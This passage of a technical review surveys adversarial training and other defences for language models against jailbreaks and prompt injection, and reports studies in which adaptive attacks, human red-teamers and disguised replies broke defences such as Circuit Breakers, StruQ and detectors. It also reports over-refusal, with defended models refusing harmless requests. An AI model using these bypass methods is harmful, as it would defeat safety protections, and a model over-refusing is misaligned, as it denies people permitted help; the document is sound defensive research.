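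R2D2 resisted every attack better than Zephyr did, but only slightly better when a second language model wrote the attack in fluent prose. The difference between attacks was larger on the benchmark's 200 self-contained requests. Zou and colleagues' search never succeeded against R2D2 on these, and asking directly worked for 1.0% of them, but the branching search still worked for 76.5%, compared with 83.0% for Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several different kinds of attack.

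The first two rows of the table also suggest that the 6.3% figure makes R2D2 look more robust than it is. Plain requests worked 15.0% of the time, so adding an optimised string more than halved the attacker's chances. Among requests that came with supporting material, such as a document to work from, the string cut the rate from 50.6% to 23.5%. An attacker would do better without the string, as was true of the one-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues' image classifiers had learned to recognise. R2D2 had probably learned, in part, to refuse requests because they contained a string of gibberish.

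R2D2 seemed to lose only a little general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation scored out of ten, it got 6.0, while Mistral 7B Instruct, a chatbot with the same base model, got 6.5. The team did not report a score for Zephyr, so it is uncertain how much of the loss the adversarial training itself caused.

### Shifting embeddings instead of choosing tokens

Even with the pool, most of R2D2's computation goes into choosing tokens. An attacker has to choose tokens, but a developer has access to the model's internals and can change each token's embedding directly after the model looks it up. The new values need not belong to any real token. The loss changes smoothly with the embedding, so PGD works much as it does on pixels.

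Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2024 as *continuous adversarial training*. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write its objective as:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(r\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid u)\right]$$

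$E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for a harmful request $x$, $h$ is a harmful reply and $r$ is a safe one. The inner loop searches for $\delta^*$, the shift that makes $h$ most likely while moving each token's embedding by at most $\epsilon$. The update then makes $h$ less likely and $r$ more likely with that shift applied. The second average is over ordinary instructions $u$ and good answers $y$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

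Unlike R2D2's away loss, the first part never levels off. Halving the probability of a harmful reply lowers the loss by 0.69 whether that probability was one half or one in a million. Training can therefore keep suppressing replies that are already very unlikely and make the model worse at everything else. Xhonneux and colleagues prevent this by cutting off the loss at a threshold. Hu and colleagues removed the threshold, which made their models more robust. They also replaced the loss on ordinary conversations with a penalty for departing from the original model's replies.

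Embedding training takes far less computation than R2D2. Fu and Wang used it to train six models in 6 to 17 minutes each. They updated only a small set of added parameters, so these times are not exactly comparable with R2D2's 16 hours on eight processors, but Hu and colleagues also reported that embedding training needs orders of magnitude less computation than text search. The next table gives Fu and Wang's results for five of the models, before and after training. The test attacks used real text. The last column is the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

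| Model | Zou and colleagues' search | Attacker model refining a prompt | Answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |

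The protection from training on shifted embeddings carried over to attacks in text, including those that another language model wrote in ordinary prose, against which R2D2 had gained little. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and attack budgets. On Llama 2, however, the success rate of a third attack, which builds its strings using only queries, rose slightly after training, from 5.6% to 8.0%.

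Adversarial training severely damages some models' ordinary answers, and common tests can miss this. Hu and colleagues found that embedding training barely changed Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which fell from 63.8% to 63.7%. But the share of requests it complied with on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 66.0% to 46.4%. Training can also make a model's written answers much worse while leaving its knowledge intact, so developers who report only multiple-choice scores will understate the damage.

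### Why the protection might reach real text

It is not obvious why this should work, because the inner loop moves the embeddings of the tokens already in a request by only a small distance. An attacker who adds a string or rewrites the request changes the number of tokens and their order, so most such inputs lie outside the perturbation set used in training.

Fu and Wang's explanation comes from a much simpler model, a linear version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each prompt to this model contains $N$ worked examples of a linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new number. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The attacker changes the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for a jailbreak string at the end of a request. If training shifts the embeddings by up to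 $\epsilon$, the error under attack stays within a bound of this form:

$$O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

Each $\sigma_i$ measures how much the model's embedding step stretches inputs in one direction, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the first term smaller, so training with larger shifts gives a better guarantee against changes to the actual inputs.

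The one-dimensional case makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose the rule is $y=wx$, the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the embedding step leaves them unchanged and the prompt is long. Fu and Wang's solution then reduces to estimating $w$ from the examples and dividing the answer by $1+\epsilon^2$:

$$\hat y\approx\frac{w\,x}{1+\epsilon^2}$$

Whatever the attacker adds to the estimate of $w$ also shrinks by this factor. At $\epsilon=1$ the attack has half its effect, but the model's output is also half the correct value. At $\epsilon=3$ both fall to a tenth. In this simple case, the model becomes robust by responding less to everything in the prompt. The bound allows for the resulting error through its second term, which does not shrink as $\epsilon$ grows.

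A language model is not linear and does not do regression, so this supports the idea that embedding shifts can protect against changed text but does not establish that real models gain their protection this way. The lower quality of ordinary answers after embedding training would fit the same pattern, but it could have other causes, such as the loss that never levels off.

Fu and Wang's bound is smaller when the $\sigma_i$ are neither very large nor very small, so they added a penalty on the spread of these values. The results were mixed. For Vicuna, the share of preferred answers rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but the attacker model's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. For Llama 3.1, the share of preferred answers fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The new method also gave the adversarial part of the loss only a fifth of its former weight, which could by itself explain the better answers and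 weaker protection on Vicuna. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

Fu, Ding and Wang (2025) gave theoretical and experimental evidence that training on added strings of one length protects against strings of quadratically greater length, as *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work. If that held exactly, training on strings of 5 tokens would protect against strings of about 25, and training on 20 tokens against about 400. A developer who searches over text could then save computation by training on short strings. The result covers longer attacks of the same type, but not requests that someone has reworded.

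### Activations and mixed attacks

Embeddings are the first set of numbers a model computes, and each layer then passes a new set, its *activations*, to the next. In *latent adversarial training*, which Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. developed in 2024, the inner loop shifts these activations instead of the embeddings. The rest of the procedure is much the same. The inner loop searches for the shift that does most to produce harmful behaviour, and an update then trains the model to behave well despite it.

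Searching the activations directly is attractive because any input that causes a failure must act through them. A developer can look for the damaging internal state without knowing which prompt would produce it, or whether any prompt would. However, the model may lose some ability by learning to resist states that no text can produce. Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed a more targeted version that removes refusal-related features from the activations, so the model has to learn to refuse without them.

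MixAT, by Dékány and colleagues (2025), partly returns to text by training on changes to the wording of a request combined with shifts in its embeddings. According to Zhang and colleagues, it takes about as long to run as embedding training alone.

Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests. Their version of MixAT used Zou and colleagues' search to generate its text attacks. "Random changes" means trying many random alterations of the request. A diffusion language model wrote the prompts for the fourth column.

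| Training | Zou and colleagues' search | Attacker model | Random changes | Diffusion-written prompts | Complied on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 66.0% |
| Embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Activations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 45.6% |

All three defences worked well against the first three attacks, and MixAT worked best. The fourth attack broke each of them on most requests. It does not use the defended model's gradients, so a better gradient search in the inner loop would not obviously have helped.

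### Poor coverage and poor search

Hu and colleagues explain this pattern by separating two sources of error in adversarial training. The first is poor search, where the inner loop misses the worst version of a training request. Work on the inner loop reduces this error but not the second, poor coverage, where the training requests do not represent the range of prompts people might write.

Their method, *distributional adversarial training*, tries to reduce both errors. To improve coverage, it needs natural prompts that are likely to draw out harmful replies. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can produce a reply to a given prompt but is poorly suited to producing a prompt for a given reply. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so Hu and colleagues fixed the beginning of a harmful reply and had one fill in the prompt before it.

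For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to defend and kept the 16 that worked best. They then ran embedding training on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

After this training, new diffusion-written prompts succeeded 32% of the time on Llama 3 8B, compared with 77% after MixAT, the best earlier method. At least one of the attacks in the comparison worked on 36% of requests, again compared with 77% for MixAT. On the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the corresponding figures were 18% and 75%. The Llama model complied with as many XSTest requests as it did after plain embedding training, so the extra protection did not come from refusing more of them. When Hu and colleagues adjusted the training so that the model complied with nearly as many as the original model, it was still about as robust to diffusion-written prompts as models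 trained with the earlier methods.

Two further experiments support the distinction between coverage and search. After training on the diffusion-written prompts without any embedding shifts, new prompts of the same kind succeeded only 23% of the time, but random changes to a request still worked on 88% of requests and Zou and colleagues' search worked on 20%. Adding the embedding search lowered the last two rates to 0% and 8%. Each half of the method therefore dealt with attacks that the other half missed.

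Both the number of training prompts and their effectiveness mattered. Raising the number per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of new prompts written by a diffusion model from 54% to 22%. In a separate comparison of models matched for how many harmless requests they answered, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of these attacks, while training on the 16 least effective stopped 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour stopped 46%, more than training on 16 ineffective ones.

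Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from training on generated prompts. Suppose the absolute value of the robust loss is at most $B$, and the total variation distance between the distributions of the diffusion model's prompts and real prompts is $\eta$ on average. Then the risk measured in training is within $2B\eta$ of the true risk. Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With $B=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. But nobody can measure $\eta$, because that would require knowing the true distribution of harmful prompts.

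The results are also less general than the argument. The large improvement is against diffusion-written prompts, and the same method produced the training prompts, so the test used new requests but not a new attack method. Against Zou and colleagues' search, the new training did slightly worse than embedding training alone (8% compared with 4%), and against the attacker model it did somewhat better (8% compared with 13%). Hu and colleagues motivate their work with translated and past-tense requests, but their main comparison includes neither. The comparison therefore shows that training on a new source of prompts protects well against that source, but it doesn't show how much of ordinary language the source covers.

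### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

The robust risk takes the worst version of each request but still averages over requests. A model that resists attack on most training requests can have a low average loss and fail badly on the rest. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, changes the average. Instead of counting every training example equally, it uses the weights that make the total loss as high as possible, within a limit on how far they may depart from equality. They measure that departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory. For a batch with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the weight of example $i$ comes out as:

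$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour the hard cases. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, equal weighting gives the last one 25% of the total weight, $T=10$ gives it 31%, and $T=1$ gives it 87%. One version of WARDEN recalculates the best $T$ for every batch. The weighting doesn't change the inner loop, so developers can add it to any of the embedding methods with little extra work.

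WARDEN helped most where the original defence was weak. Xhonneux and colleagues have a second version of their method that needs no ordinary conversations in training, because its loss compares the model's replies with those of the original model. With that version on Mistral 7B, the average attack success rate was 44.1% across four tests, one of which used plain requests. WARDEN reduced the average to 20.6%. For the standard version of embedding training, the average fell from 10.0% to about 5.7%.

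Some of the gains came with over-refusal. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate from 6.3% to zero, but the share of simple harmless questions the model handled properly fell from 100% to 65%. On Zephyr, with the second version of Xhonneux and colleagues' method, attack success fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, and the share of harmless questions handled properly fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Other combinations showed no such drop. The tests used only 40 harmful behaviours and 40 harmless questions, so a single behaviour changes the result for one attack by 2.5 percentage points, and several of the smaller improvements amount to a few cases.

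Making the weights more unequal helped only up to a point, after which attacks succeeded more often again, probably because training concentrated on too few examples. WARDEN also does not improve what Hu and colleagues call coverage, since it can only reweight examples the developer already has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples does not guarantee protection against very different attacks.

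### Embedding training against prompt injection

All of these methods target jailbreaks. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried embedding training against prompt injection and found no benefit. They wanted a fast inner loop because even the quickest gradient-based text attacks took about one GPU-minute per example. That is much less than the 20 minutes Mazeika and colleagues had faced, but for 19,157 training examples the attacks alone would still take about 320 GPU-hours.

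Their baseline was Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained on template attacks. Each training example contained a user's request, some data and an injected instruction. They used a preference loss to train the model to favour an answer to the user over an answer to the injection. For the trials, they kept the same examples and loss but added ten embeddings to the injected text. They adjusted these embeddings for 5 or 10 steps to make the model follow the injection, then updated the model. They tried scattering the embeddings through the injection, placing them together between two sentences, and placing them at the end.

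The test replayed six templates and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column shows the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4o's.

| Attack used in training | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro | Answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 23.7% |
| Text templates | 1.8% | 46.7% | 24.0% |
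| Scattered embeddings, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 18.3% |
| Scattered embeddings, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 17.2% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 18.4% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 16.9% |
| Embeddings at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 19.6% |
| Embeddings at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 17.0% |

None of the six versions matched the templates on this test, and all gave worse answers to ordinary instructions. A longer search improved security wherever the embeddings were placed, but it damaged the model's general ability, most severely when they were placed between sentences.

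This conflicts less with the jailbreak results than it seems to, because most of those studies compared embedding training with a model that had no adversarial training. By that standard, embedding training worked here too, cutting the attack success rate from 98.1% to between 2.2% and 7.0%. Chen and colleagues set a harder test by asking whether it improves on training with text attacks. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is Hu and colleagues' experiment with and without the embedding search, where the search made a large difference against random changes and optimised strings.

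The trials also cover only one 8-billion-parameter model, one preference loss and one kind of embedding attack, which adds new embeddings instead of shifting those of the existing text. The test favoured the template-trained model because it replayed attacks much like those in that model's training. Adaptive attacks later broke the same model in more than 80% of cases, so its 1.8% on the replayed attacks was a poor guide to its security. Chen and colleagues reported results for the six embedding-trained models only on the replayed templates, which don't show whether any of them would have resisted adaptive attacks better.

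## Adaptive tests of defences trained on fixed attacks, 2024 to 2026

Like the SecPO team's template-trained baseline, many published defences did far better on static tests than against adaptive attacks in studies from 2024 to 2026. Nasr and colleagues released the broadest study in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2026. They broke twelve defences and concluded that training language models on fixed attacks repeats a mistake researchers had already made with image classifiers. How far their results support that conclusion depends partly on what each defence was trained on.

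### What three of the defences trained on

In *StruQ* (2024), Chen, Piet and colleagues tried to stop prompt injection by training a model to follow instructions in the part of its input reserved for the application's request and ignore any in the part reserved for outside data. Reserved tokens separate the two parts, and a filter strips those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't imitate them. About half the training examples were ordinary. In most of the others, the data contained an extra instruction, either on its own or after a fake reply, and the model was trained to ignore it. Chen and colleagues noted that, unlike adversarial training, their method produced these examples from templates, without a search.

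The table gives attack success rates on 208 test cases. The first two rows are the kinds of template that appeared in training.

| Attack | Llama 7B, no defence | Llama 7B, StruQ | Mistral 7B, no defence | Mistral 7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction alone | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Extra instruction after a fake reply | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Strongest templates | 96% | 0–1% | 96% | 0–1% |
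| Attacker model with a branching search | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Gradient search over tokens | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Training on fairly weak templates, together with the filter, gave almost complete protection against much stronger templates. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that protection against optimised inputs was only partial. An attack they designed against their own system succeeded at most 1% of the time.

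Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks that does not depend on examples of particular attack methods. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, collected examples of harmful replies and trained a model so that its activations on them no longer resembled those of the original model. Ordinary text in the training data kept the rest of its behaviour in place. For a harmful text $h$ and an ordinary text $r$, the loss is:

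$$c_s\max\left(0,\ \cos(a_h,a'_h)\right)+c_r\left\lVert a_r-a'_r\right\rVert$$

Here $a$ stands for the original model's activations and $a'$ for the activations of the model being trained. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term falls to zero once the activations on harmful text have turned 90 degrees from the original. The second term penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text. Its weight $c_r$ starts at zero and rises until it equals $c_s$. If the training works, a model that begins a harmful reply loses the internal state it needs to continue.

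Zou and colleagues expected the method to work against any attack, because every successful jailbreak has to end in a harmful reply. The average attack success rate over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. General ability hardly changed, although the refusal rate in a test of ordinary conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

The third defence, Meta-SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained on template injections. They reported that 2% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated messages, calendars and travel bookings.

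### First retests

Zou and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers with an attack that changes the input embeddings directly, which succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3. Within about a month, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached a 100% success rate. This showed that the original test was too weak to support the claim that the defence resists embedding attacks. It did not prove that text could break the defence, because a chatbot user can't edit embeddings.

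People then broke Circuit Breakers with ordinary conversation. Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Up to three of them attempted each harmful request, and each had 30 minutes and could send several messages through a chat window, with no other access. They succeeded on 51.7% of 240 requests against Circuit Breakers, compared with 8.3% for six automated attacks combined. Successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average.

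Li and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, in which an inner loop searches for damaging shifts in the activations. The automated attacks together succeeded on 10.0% of requests and people succeeded on 75.4%, so the inner loop did not protect this model against people who could spread a request over several messages. The automated attacks used only one message, so the gap could be due to the human attackers, the longer conversations, or both.

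Automated attacks also ranked the defences in the wrong order. Cygnet, a commercial model that combines Circuit Breakers with related methods, had a reported attack success rate of 0% under automated text attacks. Human attackers succeeded against it on 70.4% of requests, more often than against Circuit Breakers alone.

For prompt injection, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences with attackers who knew the defence and had the model's weights. Every defence failed in more than half of 100 test cases. One defence, which fine-tuned the model on attacks, had cut the success rate of the original injections from 56% to 12% on an agent built on Vicuna 7B. It trained only on attacks that had already failed against the undefended model, whereas adversarial training searches for the inputs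 that do the most damage. Even so, this defence held up better than some of the others.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a detector trained to recognise injections. It flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against a Llama 3 agent. Both models were small, and the attackers had more access than most real attackers would, so the study did not show whether larger systems would fail against attackers with less access.

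### Twelve defences under stronger attack

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to break it, usually reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search. In the reinforcement-learning tests, the attacking model received each paper's explanation of the defence, and training updated its weights based on the results of its attempts. The model made 160 attempts on each test case, in 32 sessions of five. The evolutionary search could send up to 800 queries per case. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because a search can also find ways to fool an automatic grader.

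Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case tried against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and evolutionary search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. The attack that StruQ's developers had designed to test it had therefore badly understated its weakness, as such tests had often done for image defences.

Four of the other defences were detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks. Two others changed the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The table gives results for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static test used one template, and the median number of queries excludes failed searches.

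| Added defence | Static test | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
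| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks with it as without it. The agent completed equally few tasks with Protect AI's detector and was much easier to attack, so blocking a lot of legitimate work does not explain all of PIGuard's resistance. PromptGuard hardly interfered with the agent's work, but it rarely stopped even the static template.

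Adding the detector PIGuard to a more resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expected that a larger budget would raise the success rates for GPT-5 Mini. In the static test, the attack success rate had been 0% for every version of the GPT-5 Mini agent, so that test could not have shown whether a defence helped.

### An inner loop with one attack in it

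One of the twelve defences, *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), did train against a search. Its detector tells a model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text under inspection. If the model doesn't repeat the string, something in the text has probably diverted it, and the detector flags the text. The team trained this model to be easy to divert, so that it would react to injections that an ordinary model might ignore.

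Their objective has the same min-max form as adversarial training. Leaving out the fixed instructions, it is:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_c}\left(-\ell(k,g(x_c))-\alpha\,\ell(y_e,f(x_c))\right)+\beta\,\ell(k,g(x_t))\right]$$

The detecting model is $g$, the secret string is $k$, and the application's model is $f$. The inner search looks for a contaminated text $x_c$ that makes $f$ produce the attacker's chosen answer $y_e$ while $g$ still repeats $k$, so that the attack escapes detection. The outer step trains $g$ to fail to repeat $k$ on such texts and to repeat it on clean texts $x_t$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms.

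Solving the inner problem properly would take a separate search for every pairing of a user's task with an injected one. With 100 tasks, that means 9,900 searches in each round. To save computation, Liu and colleagues drew one injected task per round and searched only for a short text to put before it, using the same text for every user task. Data Sentinel in effect kept one attack, compared with R2D2's pool of 180. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that this restriction might weaken the attack in training.

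In its developers' tests, the detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It also did well against adaptive attacks, as long as the injected task differed from the user's task. Nasr and colleagues tested it with two different tasks, spam detection and sentiment analysis. Their attack evaded the detector in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

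A min-max objective therefore does not guarantee robustness when its inner search is so narrow. One-step training of image classifiers had failed similarly, because its search was too weak even though its objective was right. But nobody retrained Data Sentinel with a broader search in these studies, so the weakness could also lie in using a secret string to detect injections.

### People and programs in 2025

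Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competition and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a model, a defence and a task. In each of these, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours people, because the search ran once per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each one. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, which did better than the other two. Much of the perfect collective score therefore came from having many different attackers. However, participants did not know which defence they faced, if any, so they had less information than a fully adaptive attacker.

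Most individual submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. With PromptGuard, the success rate was higher for five of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so these rates probably also reflect differences in who took part and how much practice they had.

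### What the failures say about training data

Nasr and colleagues base their comparison with vision on Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which they group together as defences trained against existing attacks. That description fits Circuit Breakers poorly, since its developers trained on harmful replies. Grouped by what went into their training, the twelve defences look different:

- StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and three of the detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) trained on fixed attacks.
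- Data Sentinel and RPO involved some search. RPO adjusts a protective prompt, using both stored and newly generated attacks.
- Circuit Breakers trained on harmful replies.
- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON involved no training.
- Model Armor is a proprietary Google product whose training is not public.

Defences in every group failed. The searches beat RPO in 96% to 98% of cases, and the three untrained defences failed more often than PIGuard did on the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, so training on fixed attacks can't fully explain the failures. The rates are hard to compare because each defence was tested differently. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a specified word, while an attack on Meta-SecAlign had to make an agent carry out an action.

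The study also lacks the comparison that made the vision result convincing. The 2018 retest of image defences included adversarial training with PGD, which survived. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested applied this kind of training to a language model on text. Their results are good evidence that training on fixed attacks is not enough, but they do not show that training on optimised attacks would have worked better.

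The study's closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Meta-SecAlign and Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers started from. Template training lowered the success rate of the static template from 35% to 5%, but that of the search only from 100% to 96%. The training also slowed attacks, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37, but the static test greatly exaggerated the benefit.

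These query counts also partly answer the objection that the attackers had unrealistic budgets. The attackers could send 800 queries, but half of the successful searches against Meta-SecAlign needed no more than 37, which one person could type in an afternoon. The objection is stronger for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, where the attacking model trained over many attempts and had access to output probabilities that most chatbot users can't see.

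Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside data, because an injection can't change the plan and the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Because the study excluded them, its twelve failures concern defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack.

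Google had drawn similar conclusions from its own models a few months earlier. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe a set of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against successive versions of Gemini. Many defences that did well on static tests failed after small changes to an attack. They also found that models which follow instructions better can be easier to attack, so a more capable model is not necessarily more secure.

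Shi and colleagues were more positive about training than Nasr and colleagues. They fine-tuned Gemini on adversarial data and reported that this can make a model harder to attack without a noticeable loss of general ability. They call any training on such data "adversarial training", and they regard it as one layer of protection among several because nobody can list every possible attack. Their work went into Gemini 2.5. If the version that Nasr and colleagues tested had received this training, the first row of the table above describes an adversarially trained model, and the search succeeded against it in every case, with a median of 13 queries.

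### Newer models over fifteen rounds

Later models were harder to break in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Three leading language models attacked three others in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each reply and changed its approach, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first message and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds.

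Some of that increase may come from making more attempts rather than from adapting. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 unrelated messages would succeed $1-0.99^{15}$, or about 14%, of the time. A fairer test of adaptation would compare 15 adaptive messages with 15 written in advance. The rates are also much lower than those in Nasr and colleagues' study, but 15 rounds is far fewer than 800 queries, and the scenarios are different.

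Together, the three attacking models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The target models had different weaknesses despite similar average results. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of cases and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, but in one scenario the rates were 60% and 7% respectively. That scenario's rates are each based on about 15 runs, but the gap is too wide to be chance alone.

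### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best evidence that broad training without an inner loop can make attacks much harder. They screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, produced most of the training data with language models:

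1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of the kinds of content to allow and to block.
2. Have a model without safety training write requests in every category, and answers to them.
3. Translate, paraphrase and disguise these texts in many ways, including with known jailbreak methods.
4. Give a model descriptions of known jailbreak methods and have it write new attacks.
5. Train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, adding harmless text to limit false alarms.

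As Sharma and colleagues describe the process, none of these steps searches for inputs that fool the classifier being trained, so the method is closer to very broad training on known attacks than to adversarial training. Protection improved as the team added more data and more kinds of disguise, which fits Hu and colleagues' argument about coverage.

To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. They set ten questions and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

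The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable chatbot. A later version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods held out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But that test was static, and the competition's participants had not attacked this version.

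*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later red-teaming of the design, using a newer system with separate input and output classifiers and a usable refusal rate. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got the chatbot to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the usual detail. Four of them got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some attacks had the chatbot disguise its replies, at times in ways that the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the request.

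Cunningham and colleagues therefore used one classifier to check the request and the reply together. To save computation, they then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only suspicious conversations. In the production system, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that takes the chatbot's own activations as input and adds almost no computation. The table compares the four systems.

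| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost and the low refusal rate are impressive, but the evidence that the production system is more robust than the first system is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The combined results for the three newer systems are better evidence of improved robustness, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate.

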